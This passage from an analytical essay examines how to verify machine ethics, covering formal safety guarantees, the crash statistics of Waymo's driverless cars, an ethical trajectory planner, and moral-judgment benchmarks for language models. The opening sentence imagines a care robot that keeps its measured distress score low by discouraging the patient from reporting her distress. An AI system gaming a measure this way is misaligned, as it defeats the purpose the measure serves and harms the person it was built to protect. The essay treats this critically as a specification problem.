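Writing the specification is at least as difficult. Dalrymple and colleagues describe "harm" as a vague term with disputed borderline cases. Designers can replace it with something measurable, but a powerful system may then satisfy the measure while causing the harm it was meant to prevent. For example, a robot that must keep its patient's reported distress low could discourage her from reporting it.

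They list household robots that must ensure that "no harm comes to humans" among the possible applications. Ammann is more cautious, and considers the approach best suited to well-understood fields such as electrical grids. She thinks it fits poorly where results depend on what individual people do, and that a formal definition of safety for chatbots looks intractable. The cases she doubts include most of the situations in this field, from a patient refusing medicine to a language model giving moral advice.

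### From physical systems to software

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is testing the approach in a £59 million programme. The original plan was to demonstrate AI systems controlling physical infrastructure under mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, cancelled a plan to fund specialised AI for the work. He explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably soon have the necessary skills.

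ARIA later dropped a planned round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, eight projects now share £22 million to find out whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Their targets include code on millions of Android phones and systems for containing AI agents. ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyber threats, not to any failure of physical modelling. Still, security software has a much clearer specification than a care robot, and the new projects will provide little evidence about whether anyone can model a patient.

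In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan from May 2026, Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people's trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions behind them. The programme therefore also funds research into how groups with different preferences could agree on acceptable risks. The aim is for specifications to come close to what "affected publics would endorse on reflection", which faster theorem provers would not help anyone find out.

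## Crash statistics and the ethics of driverless cars

Proofs about machines in the physical world depend on data that can only come from observation, and driverless cars have produced far more of it than care robots or rescue robots have. By the end of June 2026, robotaxis from Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Crashes are also easier to judge than most moral failures, because nearly everyone agrees that running someone over is bad. If statistics can settle how well a machine treats people, they are most likely to do so for driverless cars.

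### Miles without a death

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were no more deadly than human drivers. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven.

If each mile counts as a trial, the rule of 3 gives the distance a fleet must cover without a death to support the same rate at 95% confidence:

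$$n \approx \frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years.

A fleet could easily fail this test despite being much safer than human drivers. Human driving leads to about three deaths in 275 million miles. A fleet half as deadly would average 1.5 deaths over that distance, and would complete it without a death only 22% of the time. After one death, it would need about 435 million miles in total to support the same claim, and after two deaths, about 578 million.

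Passing the test also shows only that the fleet is probably no worse than human drivers. Showing an improvement takes much longer because chance can easily hide a small difference. Let $H$ be the human death rate and $\lambda$ the fleet's lower one. Over $n$ miles, the fleet should have $(H-\lambda)n$ fewer deaths than human drivers, but its own total varies by chance with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{\lambda n}$. The expected difference grows in proportion to the distance and the random variation only with its square root, so the difference eventually stands out. At 95% confidence, this happens when

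$$(H-\lambda)\,n = 1.645\sqrt{\lambda n}, \quad \text{so} \quad n = \lambda\left(\frac{1.645}{H-\lambda}\right)^2$$

For a fleet that is 20% safer, $n$ is about 5 billion miles. Human drivers would cause about 54 deaths over that distance and the fleet about 43. The fleet would still have only an even chance of passing, since its actual total is about as likely to be above 43 as below. To raise the chance to 80%, Kalra and Paddock replace 1.645 with 2.487, which increases the distance to 11 billion miles. A fleet only 5% safer would need 215 billion miles for the same chance.

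Injuries and minor crashes are much more common, so they need less driving.

| What the fleet must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, given a perfect record | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| 20% better, with an 80% chance of passing | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that calculations like these use the normal distribution (the bell curve), which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. This doesn't affect the 275 million figure, which doesn't use that distribution, and hardly affects the 11 billion figure, because even the safer fleet would have about a hundred deaths over that distance. But it matters for a very safe fleet. If a fleet had 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, the formula would give only 177 million miles, which can't be right,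 because even a fleet with no deaths would need 275 million. An exact calculation gives about 580 million, which is still a long way to drive but much less than the billions of miles usually quoted.

### Failures rarer than fatal crashes

Aircraft engineers faced the same problem much earlier. A common target for software that could crash an airliner is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. At 25 miles per hour, the death rate on roads with human drivers is about 270 per billion hours of driving. Supporting the aircraft target by testing alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

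Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no statistical method could measure reliability at this level. They considered two shortcuts. One was to extrapolate from how quickly failures became rarer as programmers fixed faults, but this still required far too much testing. The other was to have separate teams write several versions of the program, so that one could cover for another. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But two teams can misread the same requirement, and confirming that the versions almost never fail together takes as much testing as measuring the reliability of a single program directly.

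Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise found that engineers can justify only "relatively modest" claims. In 1993 he and Lorenzo Strigini put the difficulty in Bayesian terms. Suppose an assessor starts with no opinion about the failure rate and treats every rate as equally likely. After $t$ hours without a failure, the probability of another $s$ hours without one is

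$$\int_0^\infty t e^{-\lambda t}\, e^{-\lambda s}\, d\lambda = \frac{t}{t+s}$$

If $s = t$, this probability is one half. A year without failure therefore justifies only 50% confidence that a second year will also be free of failure. An assessor who wants more confidence needs other evidence, such as a proof about the software or a long record with similar systems. The same arithmetic applies to rare failures of AI agents.

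### Waymo's record

In Waymo's published comparison with human drivers, its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles through June 2026, against 3.77 for the human benchmark. That is about 180 crashes, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,020 expected at the benchmark rate. The cars were in three crashes with a serious injury or a death, compared with about 58 expected.

Chance can't explain differences this large. If the human benchmark were exact, the 95% interval for the reduction in injury crashes would run from about 80% to 85%. The benchmark is a bigger source of doubt, since nobody records human driving as thoroughly as Waymo records its cars' driving.

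Waymo's researchers started with police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaving out freeways. They gave more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because dense areas have more crashes. They also counted vehicles in crashes rather than crashes. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. The second rate is the fair comparison for a Waymo car.

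Finally, the researchers adjusted for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that human drivers never report to the police. Without this adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.56 crashes per million miles and the reduction would be 74%. The adjustment overstates the reduction if people in these cities report a larger share of crashes than the national estimate, but it accounts for little of the reduction.

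The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, which is right for estimating what would happen if Waymo's cars replaced today's drivers. Sober, attentive drivers would be a harder standard to beat, but nobody knows how many miles they drive.

In an outside study, *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger dealt with under-reporting in the opposite way, by leaving out incidents in the companies' crash reports that were too minor for a reasonable person to report to the police. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles.

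The close agreement on injuries is good evidence because the two studies used different criteria for counting crashes. The results for individual cities agree less. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes, while IIHS found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes. Both could be correct, since they cover different periods and kinds of crash. But anyone deciding whether to allow robotaxis in a new city shouldn't expect the 82% figure to hold there.

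### Deaths and software updates

Waymo includes deaths in its count of serious injuries and says it has not driven far enough to compare deaths separately. At the 2013 national rate, human driving would have led to about three deaths over the same distance. Even without a death, Waymo's record would fall just short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated. If they had used the 2015 rate of 1.12 deaths per 100 million miles, as later RAND testimony did, about 267 million would have been enough. The human rate was 1.73 in 1994, so the distance required depends on which year's drivers the cars have to match. The national rate also includes freeways, trucks and motorcycles, which makes it a poor benchmark for robotaxis on city streets.

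The large reduction in serious injuries makes it likely that Waymo's cars also cause fewer deaths. This inference holds only if deaths fall roughly in line with serious injuries, which they might not if a software fault rarely caused a crash but usually killed someone when it did. There is also some evidence from simulations in which Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with the company's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. However, humans had caused all of these crashes, and a machine may cause other kinds.

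Software updates make the mileage harder to interpret, because the cars on the road today may differ from those that drove many of the recorded miles. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, made this point to Sataua for *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo replies that most of its miles are recent, that splitting them by software version would weaken the statistics, and that it judges each new version by a separate process before release.

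Suppose an update doubled the rate of injury crashes, from 0.67 to 1.34 per million miles. After a million miles, the pooled rate would have risen by less than half a percent, too little to notice. If Waymo tracked the new version separately, it would need about 14 million miles for an 80% chance of detecting the change. That might take weeks, since its cars drive millions of miles a week. The same approach would not work for deaths. If the old version caused one death in 500 million miles, detecting a doubling would take about 4.6 billion miles, and Waymo would have replaced the software many times before then.

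### Two fleets with the same total

Even a perfectly measured injury rate leaves out who gets hurt. The table gives invented figures for injuries per 100 million miles.

| | People in vehicles | Pedestrians | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Fleet A | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Fleet B | 8 | 12 | 20 |

Both companies could truthfully advertise 80% fewer injuries, but fleet B injures 20% more pedestrians than human drivers do. Someone who cares only about total harm has no reason to prefer either fleet, while someone who thinks a new technology should not leave any group worse off would reject fleet B, especially as pedestrians bear the extra risk without benefiting from the rides.

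Passengers, though, might well choose fleet B, because it injures fewer than half as many people in vehicles. A company competing for customers therefore has some incentive to build it.

More detailed statistics would reveal the problem with fleet B, but they wouldn't settle what a fair division is. Compared with fleet A, a fleet C that injured 24 people in vehicles and no pedestrians would injure two fewer pedestrians but six more people in vehicles. People could reasonably disagree about whether that is better, even after another billion miles of data.

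Waymo publishes a breakdown, and its record is very different from fleet B's. Its cars had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with 93 expected from human drivers, and 9 with cyclists, compared with 65. Crashes with pedestrians make up about 4% of its injury crashes, compared with 9% in the benchmark. On this evidence, pedestrians have benefited more than most other road users.

### Driving into a closed lane

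On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo told Sataua that these incidents caused no injuries or collisions. California's Department of Motor Vehicles still barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

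A DMV spokesperson, quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, called the cars an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. The cars had continued to do this even after similar incidents in May led to restrictions and corrective measures.

None of this worsens Waymo's published record. The human benchmark covers only surface streets, and Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. If the company included freeways, these trips would slightly improve its injury rate, because they added miles without injuries. Police crash records also don't show how often human drivers enter a closure without hitting anyone, so there is no human rate to compare with.

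The DMV was right not to wait for an injury rate, which would have shown the problem only after several people had been hurt. A car that drives among road workers puts them at risk whether or not it hits them. Near misses are also more common than injuries, so they can reveal a fault sooner.

Counting broken rules would not be a good substitute for counting injuries, though, because good drivers sometimes break rules. A car may have to cross a solid line to give a cyclist enough room, or edge past a red light to let an ambulance through. A count of violations would treat both as failures and give a better score to a car that blocked the ambulance. To use the count as a measure of ethical driving, someone would have to decide whether each violation was justified. The freeway cases seem easy to judge, since neither Sataua nor KQED reports any reason for the cars to be there.

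California's new rules for driverless cars allow penalties for how a car behaves even when no one gets hurt. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, the cars must stay out of certain areas during a public safety incident, and any car already inside must leave. If a company's cars don't comply, its permit may be restricted or suspended "depending on the circumstances".

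### A planner that divides risk

Injury counts show how a fleet has divided harm among people only after they have been hurt. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents software that evaluates, before every movement of the car, how harm would be divided.

The planner generates many possible paths and estimates the risk that each would pose to every road user nearby. Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other people are going. The harm comes from a formula fitted to American crash data, and depends mainly on how abruptly a collision would change someone's speed. If a 1,500-kilogram car going 30 miles per hour hits a 75-kilogram pedestrian, the pedestrian's speed changes by almost 29 miles per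 hour and the car's by less than 1.5. The formula also treats people on foot or on bicycles as less protected than people in vehicles, and it deliberately ignores age and gender.

The planner first sets aside any path whose risk exceeds a maximum acceptable level, unless there is no alternative. The car might stay behind a group of cyclists, for instance, because overtaking them would be too dangerous. The planner then scores the remaining paths on comfort, progress and four principles for distributing risk. In the table, $R_i$ is the risk to road user $i$, $H_i$ is the harm that person could suffer, and $N$ is the number of road users.

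| Principle | Cost | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes | $J_B = \frac{1}{N}\sum R_i$ | Keep the overall risk low |
| Equality | $J_E$ = the average difference in risk between two road users | Avoid large inequalities in risk |
| Maximin | $J_M = (\max H_i)^\gamma$, with $\gamma \geq 1$ | Limit the worst possible harm, however unlikely |
| Responsibility | $J_R = \sum r_i R_i$, with $0 \leq r_i < 1$ | Give less weight to people who created the danger |

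The total cost of the risk is

$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R$$

where the weights $w$ determine how much each principle counts. The planner takes the path with the lowest total cost and repeats the whole process at the next time step.

The formulas show what the principles imply in particular cases, and some results are strange. Suppose a car can take either of two paths past a cyclist. The paths are equal in comfort, progress and worst-case harm, nobody is to blame for the danger, and all the weights are 1.

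| Path | Passenger's risk | Cyclist's risk | Bayes | Equality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.06 |

The planner picks path 2, which triples the passenger's risk without lowering the cyclist's. This illustrates the levelling-down objection to equality, which is that equality can count in favour of an outcome that is worse for some people and better for nobody. A lower weight on equality would avoid the problem here, since the planner picks path 1 whenever $w_E$ is less than half of $w_B$.

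The responsibility principle has a more serious fault, at least as the 2022 paper prints it. Geisslinger and colleagues want the planner to care less about people who cause danger, but never to seek to endanger them. Combining the Bayes and responsibility terms gives

$$w_B \sum \left(\frac{1}{N} - r_i\right) R_i$$

If there are four road users and a pedestrian who runs into the road has $r_i = 0.5$, the number in brackets is −0.25. This part of the cost then *falls* as the danger to the pedestrian rises. Dividing the responsibility term by $N$, as is already done with the Bayes term, would fix this problem.

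The published simulations could not have revealed this. Geisslinger and colleagues ran 2,000 traffic scenarios set in cities, in the countryside and on highways. Some were recorded on real roads and others were designed to be dangerous. The simulated road users followed fixed paths regardless of what the car did, so the researchers left the responsibility principle out of the test.

They compared the ethical planner with a "selfish" one, which minimised only the risk to its own car, and a standard one that ignored risk, using the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. Both planners that considered risk did better than the standard one. The ethical planner put its own car at slightly more risk than the selfish one did, but put other people at much lower risk, especially pedestrians and cyclists. The increase for the car was smaller than the reduction for those two groups.

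This comparison is partly circular, because the ethical planner was minimising the same risk estimates that the researchers then measured. The simulated accidents are a better test, though the researchers still used a formula to calculate the harm. In those accidents, the ethical planner's advantage for people outside the car was less clear, and Geisslinger and colleagues describe the harm to some of these people as similar under the ethical and selfish planners. They attribute the discrepancy to errors in the risk model and to the small number of accidents. Two thousand scenarios are enough to compare estimated risks, but they produce too few crashes to show reliably who gets hurt.

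Later work has concentrated on predicting other road users' movements. *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023) modifies the same planner and improves its prediction network. Better forecasts would make the risk estimates more accurate but would not help anyone choose the weights.

In their tests, Geisslinger and colleagues gave every principle the same weight. They would like all road users to agree on the weights used in practice, and plan to survey people's preferences, but they also call individual choice an important requirement. If that means letting passengers adjust their own cars, many would have a reason to choose settings close to the selfish planner's, and the pedestrians who bore the extra risk would have no say.

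## Scoring language models on moral questions

Bad moral advice from a language model is harder to recognise than a crash, so testers need another way to tell good results from bad. They usually ask the model about moral dilemmas and compare its answers with people's.

### Agreement with ethicists

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, built some of the first programs that gave ethical advice. *Black Box Deployed* (Brophy, 2025) describes one of them, MedEthEx, which applied four principles of medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy and acting justly. The Andersons also proposed the ethical Turing test, which compares a program's choices with an ethicist's.

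Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz objected that matching verdicts cannot replace a design that people can check and hold someone accountable for. A program that had memorised an ethicist's answers would score perfectly, but its score would not predict what it would do in a new case. An inspector could at least trace each MedEthEx recommendation back to the principles. Nobody can yet do this with a large language model, so a misleading score is harder to catch.

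Some later versions of the test ask people to guess which answers came from a machine. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), a language model failed because people could tell its moral explanations from human ones, but they also rated its explanations as better. A model's answers can be recognisable without being morally worse, so this kind of failure is weak evidence about whether anyone should take its advice.

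Most researchers test language models on moral questions by comparing the models' judgments with a reference standard, such as the opinions of online workers or experts. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), surveyed 69 papers that evaluated the moral abilities of language models and found that 52 used this method.

### What 200 answers are worth

A test is reliable if it gives about the same result when repeated, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Bathroom scales that always read five kilograms too high are reliable but not valid. Similarly, a model that answered every moral question with "it depends" would be perfectly consistent, but that would not be evidence of good judgment.

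Even the number of questions can be misleading. Suppose a model agrees with a panel of ethicists on 90% of 200 separate dilemmas, which are a random sample of the dilemmas it will face. The 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{200}} \approx 0.042$$

or about 4 percentage points.

Now suppose the 200 questions are really 20 dilemmas, each in ten wordings, and the results for different wordings of the same dilemma have a correlation of 0.5. This means that if the model disagrees with the ethicists on one wording, it has a 55% chance of disagreeing on any other wording of that dilemma, instead of the usual 10%. Errors then come in groups, and the variance of the overall score grows by a factor of

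$$1 + (m-1)\rho = 1 + 9 \times 0.5 = 5.5$$

where $m$ is the number of wordings and $\rho$ is the correlation. The margin of error grows by the square root of 5.5, to nearly 10 points. The 200 answers are worth only about 36 independent ones.

More wordings would barely help. With a hundred wordings of each dilemma, the tester would have 2,000 answers and still a margin of error of about 9 points, because answers to 20 dilemmas with this correlation can never give more information than 40 independent answers. Doubling the number of dilemmas would reduce the margin to about 7 points with only 400 answers. Rewording is still useful for finding out whether a model's answers depend on the wording.

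### From "Case 1" to "(A)"

In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) began by repeating an experiment in which Takemoto gave language models tens of thousands of scenarios. In each one, a driverless car's brakes fail and it must kill one of two groups. The models had to reply "Case 1" or "Case 2", and Takemoto used their choices to infer whom they favoured.

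Oh and Demberg got almost the same results as Takemoto with LLaMa2-7B-chat, a small model from Meta. When they replaced the labels on the two options with "(A)" and "(B)", the model almost always either chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer, and nearly all its apparent moral preferences reversed.

These preferences had appeared because Takemoto's program had not balanced the scenarios. In choices between old and young people, "Case 1" favoured the old about three times as often as it favoured the young. A model that replied "Case 1" every time would therefore have seemed to favour the old.

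Oh and Demberg corrected the imbalance and tested four open models on 16 versions of each question. They changed the labels, the order of the options, the punctuation between sections and the phrasing of the instructions, none of which should matter morally. The table shows how often a model's choice differed from its choice in the original version, excluding invalid answers.

| Model | New labels, "(A)" and "(B)" | Two vertical bars between sections | Instruction phrased as a question | Same choice in all 16 versions |
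|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMa2-7B-chat | 53% | 25% | 69% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 38% | 12% | 9% | 0.01% |
| LLaMa3-8B-Instruct | 36% | 28% | 30% | 1.3% |
| LLaMa3.1-70B-Instruct | 20% | 11% | 11% | 12.6% |

The last column makes the largest model look worse than it is, because a single change in 16 versions counts as a failure. On average, a rewording changed about 21% of that model's choices. A model that guessed at random would give the same answer in all 16 versions 0.003% of the time.

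Some of the instability may also be harmless. In scenarios where the groups differed only in gender, every rewording changed more than 60% of the largest model's answers. Someone who thinks a man's life and a woman's life are equally valuable has no reason to pick either, and if the instructions demand a choice, something trivial will decide it. The same model was much steadier when the choice was between people and pets, where changes in punctuation affected only 4% to 7% of answers.

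That defence has limits, because swapping the labels changed the answer in 54% of the choices between people and pets. Oh and Demberg conclude that the models lack the capacity for moral reasoning in dilemmas. Their results more clearly support the narrower conclusion that one wording of a forced choice is not enough to infer a model's values.

### Ranking moral wrongs

The four models in that table are now old, but Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found a similar problem in newer ones. Between January and April 2026 they tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 and Llama 4. Each question described two wrongs in one sentence apiece, and the model had to choose the worse one.

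Each wrong broke one of seven principles from moral psychology: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. The researchers wrote six sets of 21 questions, one for each pair of principles, with wrongs ranging from severe to mild. They asked every question twice, with the two wrongs in opposite orders. They read off the probability that the model's first word would be "1" or "2" instead of collecting many replies.

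The test checked whether the choices were transitive, as the humanoid robot's comparisons had to be. If a model picks cruelty as worse than disloyalty, disloyalty as worse than unfairness, and unfairness as worse than cruelty, no ranking fits all three choices. The test needs no answer key because transitivity does not require any particular ranking.

Testing five models on six sets in two orders gave 60 results. In 36 of them, the model's more probable choices fitted a single ranking. A model choosing at random would produce a consistent ranking only about once in 416 attempts, because there are $2^{21}$ ways to answer 21 questions and only $7!$ rankings of seven principles. GPT-5.2 did best, with consistent rankings in 10 of its 12 results.

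However, the rankings depended heavily on the order of the options. In 26 of the 30 pairs of results, reversing the order changed the ranking or where the choices failed to form a consistent one. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst wrong when the options were in their original order and the second least bad when they were reversed. A change could be as small as two neighbouring principles swapping places, so the figure does not show that most rankings changed drastically.

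The influence of order also weakens the better result. If the questions listed the principles in a fixed sequence, a model that always picked the first option would produce a perfectly consistent ranking that matched that sequence.

Averaging hid the effects of set and order. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all six sets and both orders, four of the five models produced a consistent ranking, and all four put physical harm first and disloyalty last. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from individual sets. Suppose a model calls physical harm worse with probability 0.95 when it comes first and 0.25 when it comes second. The average of 0.6 looks like a mild but stable preference, but a user who asks only once gets an answer that depends mostly on which option she mentioned first.

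The researchers acknowledge that people's moral judgments also shift with order and wording, and they do not claim that models are worse. They had to switch off the models' step-by-step reasoning to read the probabilities. It is not yet known whether reasoning would make the choices more stable.

### Right answers and right reasons

In February 2026 Julia Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, published a plan in *Nature* for better tests. They distinguish moral performance (giving morally appropriate answers) from moral competence (giving them based on morally relevant considerations). *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) traces the distinction to Noam Chomsky, who separated a speaker's knowledge of a language from how the speaker uses it on particular occasions.

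Haas and colleagues describe three obstacles to testing for competence. One, which they call the facsimile problem, is that a model may be reproducing moral arguments from its training data instead of reasoning about the case. Joshua May, a co-author, told the UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news service, that tests designed for humans are unsuitable because the models have already seen the questions, answers and commentary. The researchers therefore propose new questions meant to expose a model that is guessing what people want to hear. One involves artificial insemination and an unusual family relationship, presumably because a model that relied on surface similarity might mistake the case for incest.

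Another obstacle is that many features of a situation can affect what is right, while others make no difference. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, whereas the day of the week does not matter. The researchers propose changing one feature at a time to see whether the answer changes only when it should. They also want testers to repeat each scenario in different formats, because models have given opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice and open-ended form.

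The remaining obstacle is pluralism. Moral standards vary between cultures and between areas of life, and a model can argue from several incompatible positions. Haas and colleagues suggest an international effort to develop tests for particular cultures.

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) applies part of this plan. It checks whether a model identifies the same morally relevant features after someone adds details that should not matter. This avoids having one language model grade another without an agreed standard, which the paper compares to students marking each other's homework. But stability only shows reliability, since a model that named "harm" as the relevant feature of every case would be completely stable while missing every other relevant feature.

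Testers also have to decide which details are irrelevant. The day of the week is an easy case, but people disagree about whether a patient's age should affect who gets a transplant, or whether it matters that someone in danger is a stranger. Testers who treat age as irrelevant are therefore adopting one side of a moral disagreement.

### The case for judging behaviour alone

Brophy thinks competence in this sense is the wrong requirement for deployment. He assumes language models have no moral understanding and asks only whether they reliably act as a good person would, respond to relevant facts, accept correction and give reasons that people can assess. He compares this standard to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of "competence without comprehension". On this view, a hospital choosing an advice system should care about the advice, just as a patient cares more about whether a drug works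 than about how it works.

Brophy also accepts explanations that a model constructs after reaching its answer, if the reasons are good. Snoswell and colleagues, however, want the stated reasons to be the ones that produced the verdict, because otherwise a good explanation in one case doesn't indicate how the model will judge the next. None of the 69 papers in their survey tested whether the stated reasons had produced the verdict.

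The functionalist view seems right in principle, since a model's lack of comprehension would do no harm if it always behaved well. But it is hard to show that a model always behaves well. Showing that its failure rate is very low takes tens of thousands of trials without a failure, and on moral questions people would have to judge every answer. Brophy admits that current tools cannot give rigorous guarantees. Haas and colleagues value competence partly because they think it is likely to be the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale. Evidence about *why* a model gives its answers could therefore be useful even to someone who cares only about its behaviour.

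### Tidy cases and untidy ones

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) examined the ability to notice what is morally important, which most tests leave out. A typical test question mentions only relevant facts, uses words like "steal" and "lie", and ends by asking what someone should do, so its writer has already done much of the noticing for the model.

In their first experiment, the researchers used 12 cases from published datasets. Six language models and a group of people without philosophical training identified the morally relevant features of each case, weighed them, explained why they mattered, reached a conclusion and listed what other information would be useful. The researchers picked the best human response to each case. 590 people compared pairs of responses without knowing which came from a machine. No model did significantly worse than the humans on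 any of the five tasks, and several did better.

For their second experiment, they wrote 12 new cases that contained irrelevant details and no morally loaded language. They also recruited professional philosophers to answer them. This time, three of the models did significantly worse than the untrained humans at identifying relevant features.

The researchers analysed the comparisons with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a score $\beta$. The probability that system $i$ beats system $j$ is

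$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

The table uses this formula to convert the published scores into expected win rates against the human responses on the first task, which was to identify relevant features. A dash means the difference was not statistically significant.

| Model | Published cases | New cases with irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | – |
| o1 | 56% | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
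| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – |

Kilov and colleagues conclude that standard tests may greatly overestimate the models. That is plausible, but the drop could come from the irrelevant details or from other differences between the experiments. The models may have seen the published cases in training, and the experiments used different human responses and different judges, who lived mostly in North America in the first and mostly in Britain in the second.

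The second experiment's sample was also smaller than it looks. Of its 2,688 comparisons, 672 involved Claude, but Claude had written only 12 responses. Hundreds of judgments can show fairly precisely what people thought of those 12 responses, but they give much less information about how Claude would handle other cases.

The philosophers did no better than the untrained people on any task. Perhaps philosophical training doesn't help with everyday cases. Or the judges, who were members of the public, may have failed to recognise better reasoning or responded partly to style. If so, the experiments measured how persuasive the responses were more than how good they were.

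### The trouble with an answer key

Snoswell and colleagues have a more basic objection to most moral tests. They argue that reasonable people disagree on most complex questions, so outside extreme cases there is no single correct answer for a model to match.

Taking the majority view does not solve the problem, because majority views on different questions can contradict each other even when each person's views are consistent. Suppose three ethicists consider a patient who refuses her medicine.

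| | Does she understand the risk? | Must the robot accept any refusal from someone who understands the risk? | Should the robot accept her refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethicist 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ethicist 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Ethicist 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each ethicist's answers are consistent, the majority's first two answers imply that the robot should accept the refusal, which contradicts its third. A model that agreed with the majority on the first two questions and then reasoned correctly would lose a mark on the third, and a model could get full marks only by contradicting itself.

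Snoswell and colleagues propose replacing the answer key with a test of whether the model is a reasonable agent. Such an agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, supports them with adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike and makes only reasonable mistakes. They take this idea of reasonableness from the philosopher John Rawls, who thought that people with different moral views could still cooperate on fair terms. A reasonable model would at least be predictable, and people could take precautions against its errors.

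This is a better standard for disputed cases, but in practice it is an answer key that allows several answers, and someone still has to decide which answers to accept. People who disagree about euthanasia may also disagree about whether the opposing view is reasonable. Snoswell and colleagues note that researchers have hardly begun to test whether models stay within the range of acceptable answers.

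A range can also be too wide. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (2026), Lazar gives the example of a strict libertarian who thinks morality requires little more than leaving other people alone. Lazar considers this view unattractive but reasonable in a person, and asks whether people should accept it in a far more powerful machine.

### How good the newer models are

Lazar, a philosopher who worked on both *Discerning What Matters* and *Beyond Verdicts*, has become much more optimistic about the models since those studies. He now thinks the best ones are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human, and that reasoning about a single case described in text is "either solved or solvable".

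Part of his evidence concerns MoReBench, a benchmark of 1,000 moral cases. For each case, philosophers wrote a rubric, a list of criteria for a good analysis, and an automated judge checked which criteria a model's analysis met. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, point out that the philosophers and the models did different tasks. The philosophers listed everything a good analysis should include, while the models wrote ordinary answers, which may sensibly leave things out. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write rubrics for 100 of the cases and measured how much of the philosophers' rubrics the models' rubrics covered.

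| Model | Score for an ordinary answer | Score for a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71% | 89% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 84% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 54% | 86% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 54% | 81% |

The comparison shows that the original scores understated the models' knowledge. Of the philosophers' rubrics, 44% broke the benchmark's own rule about generality, and rewriting the criteria raised the models' scores by an average of 18 points. A score of 70% on the original test may therefore reflect badly written criteria as much as bad reasoning.

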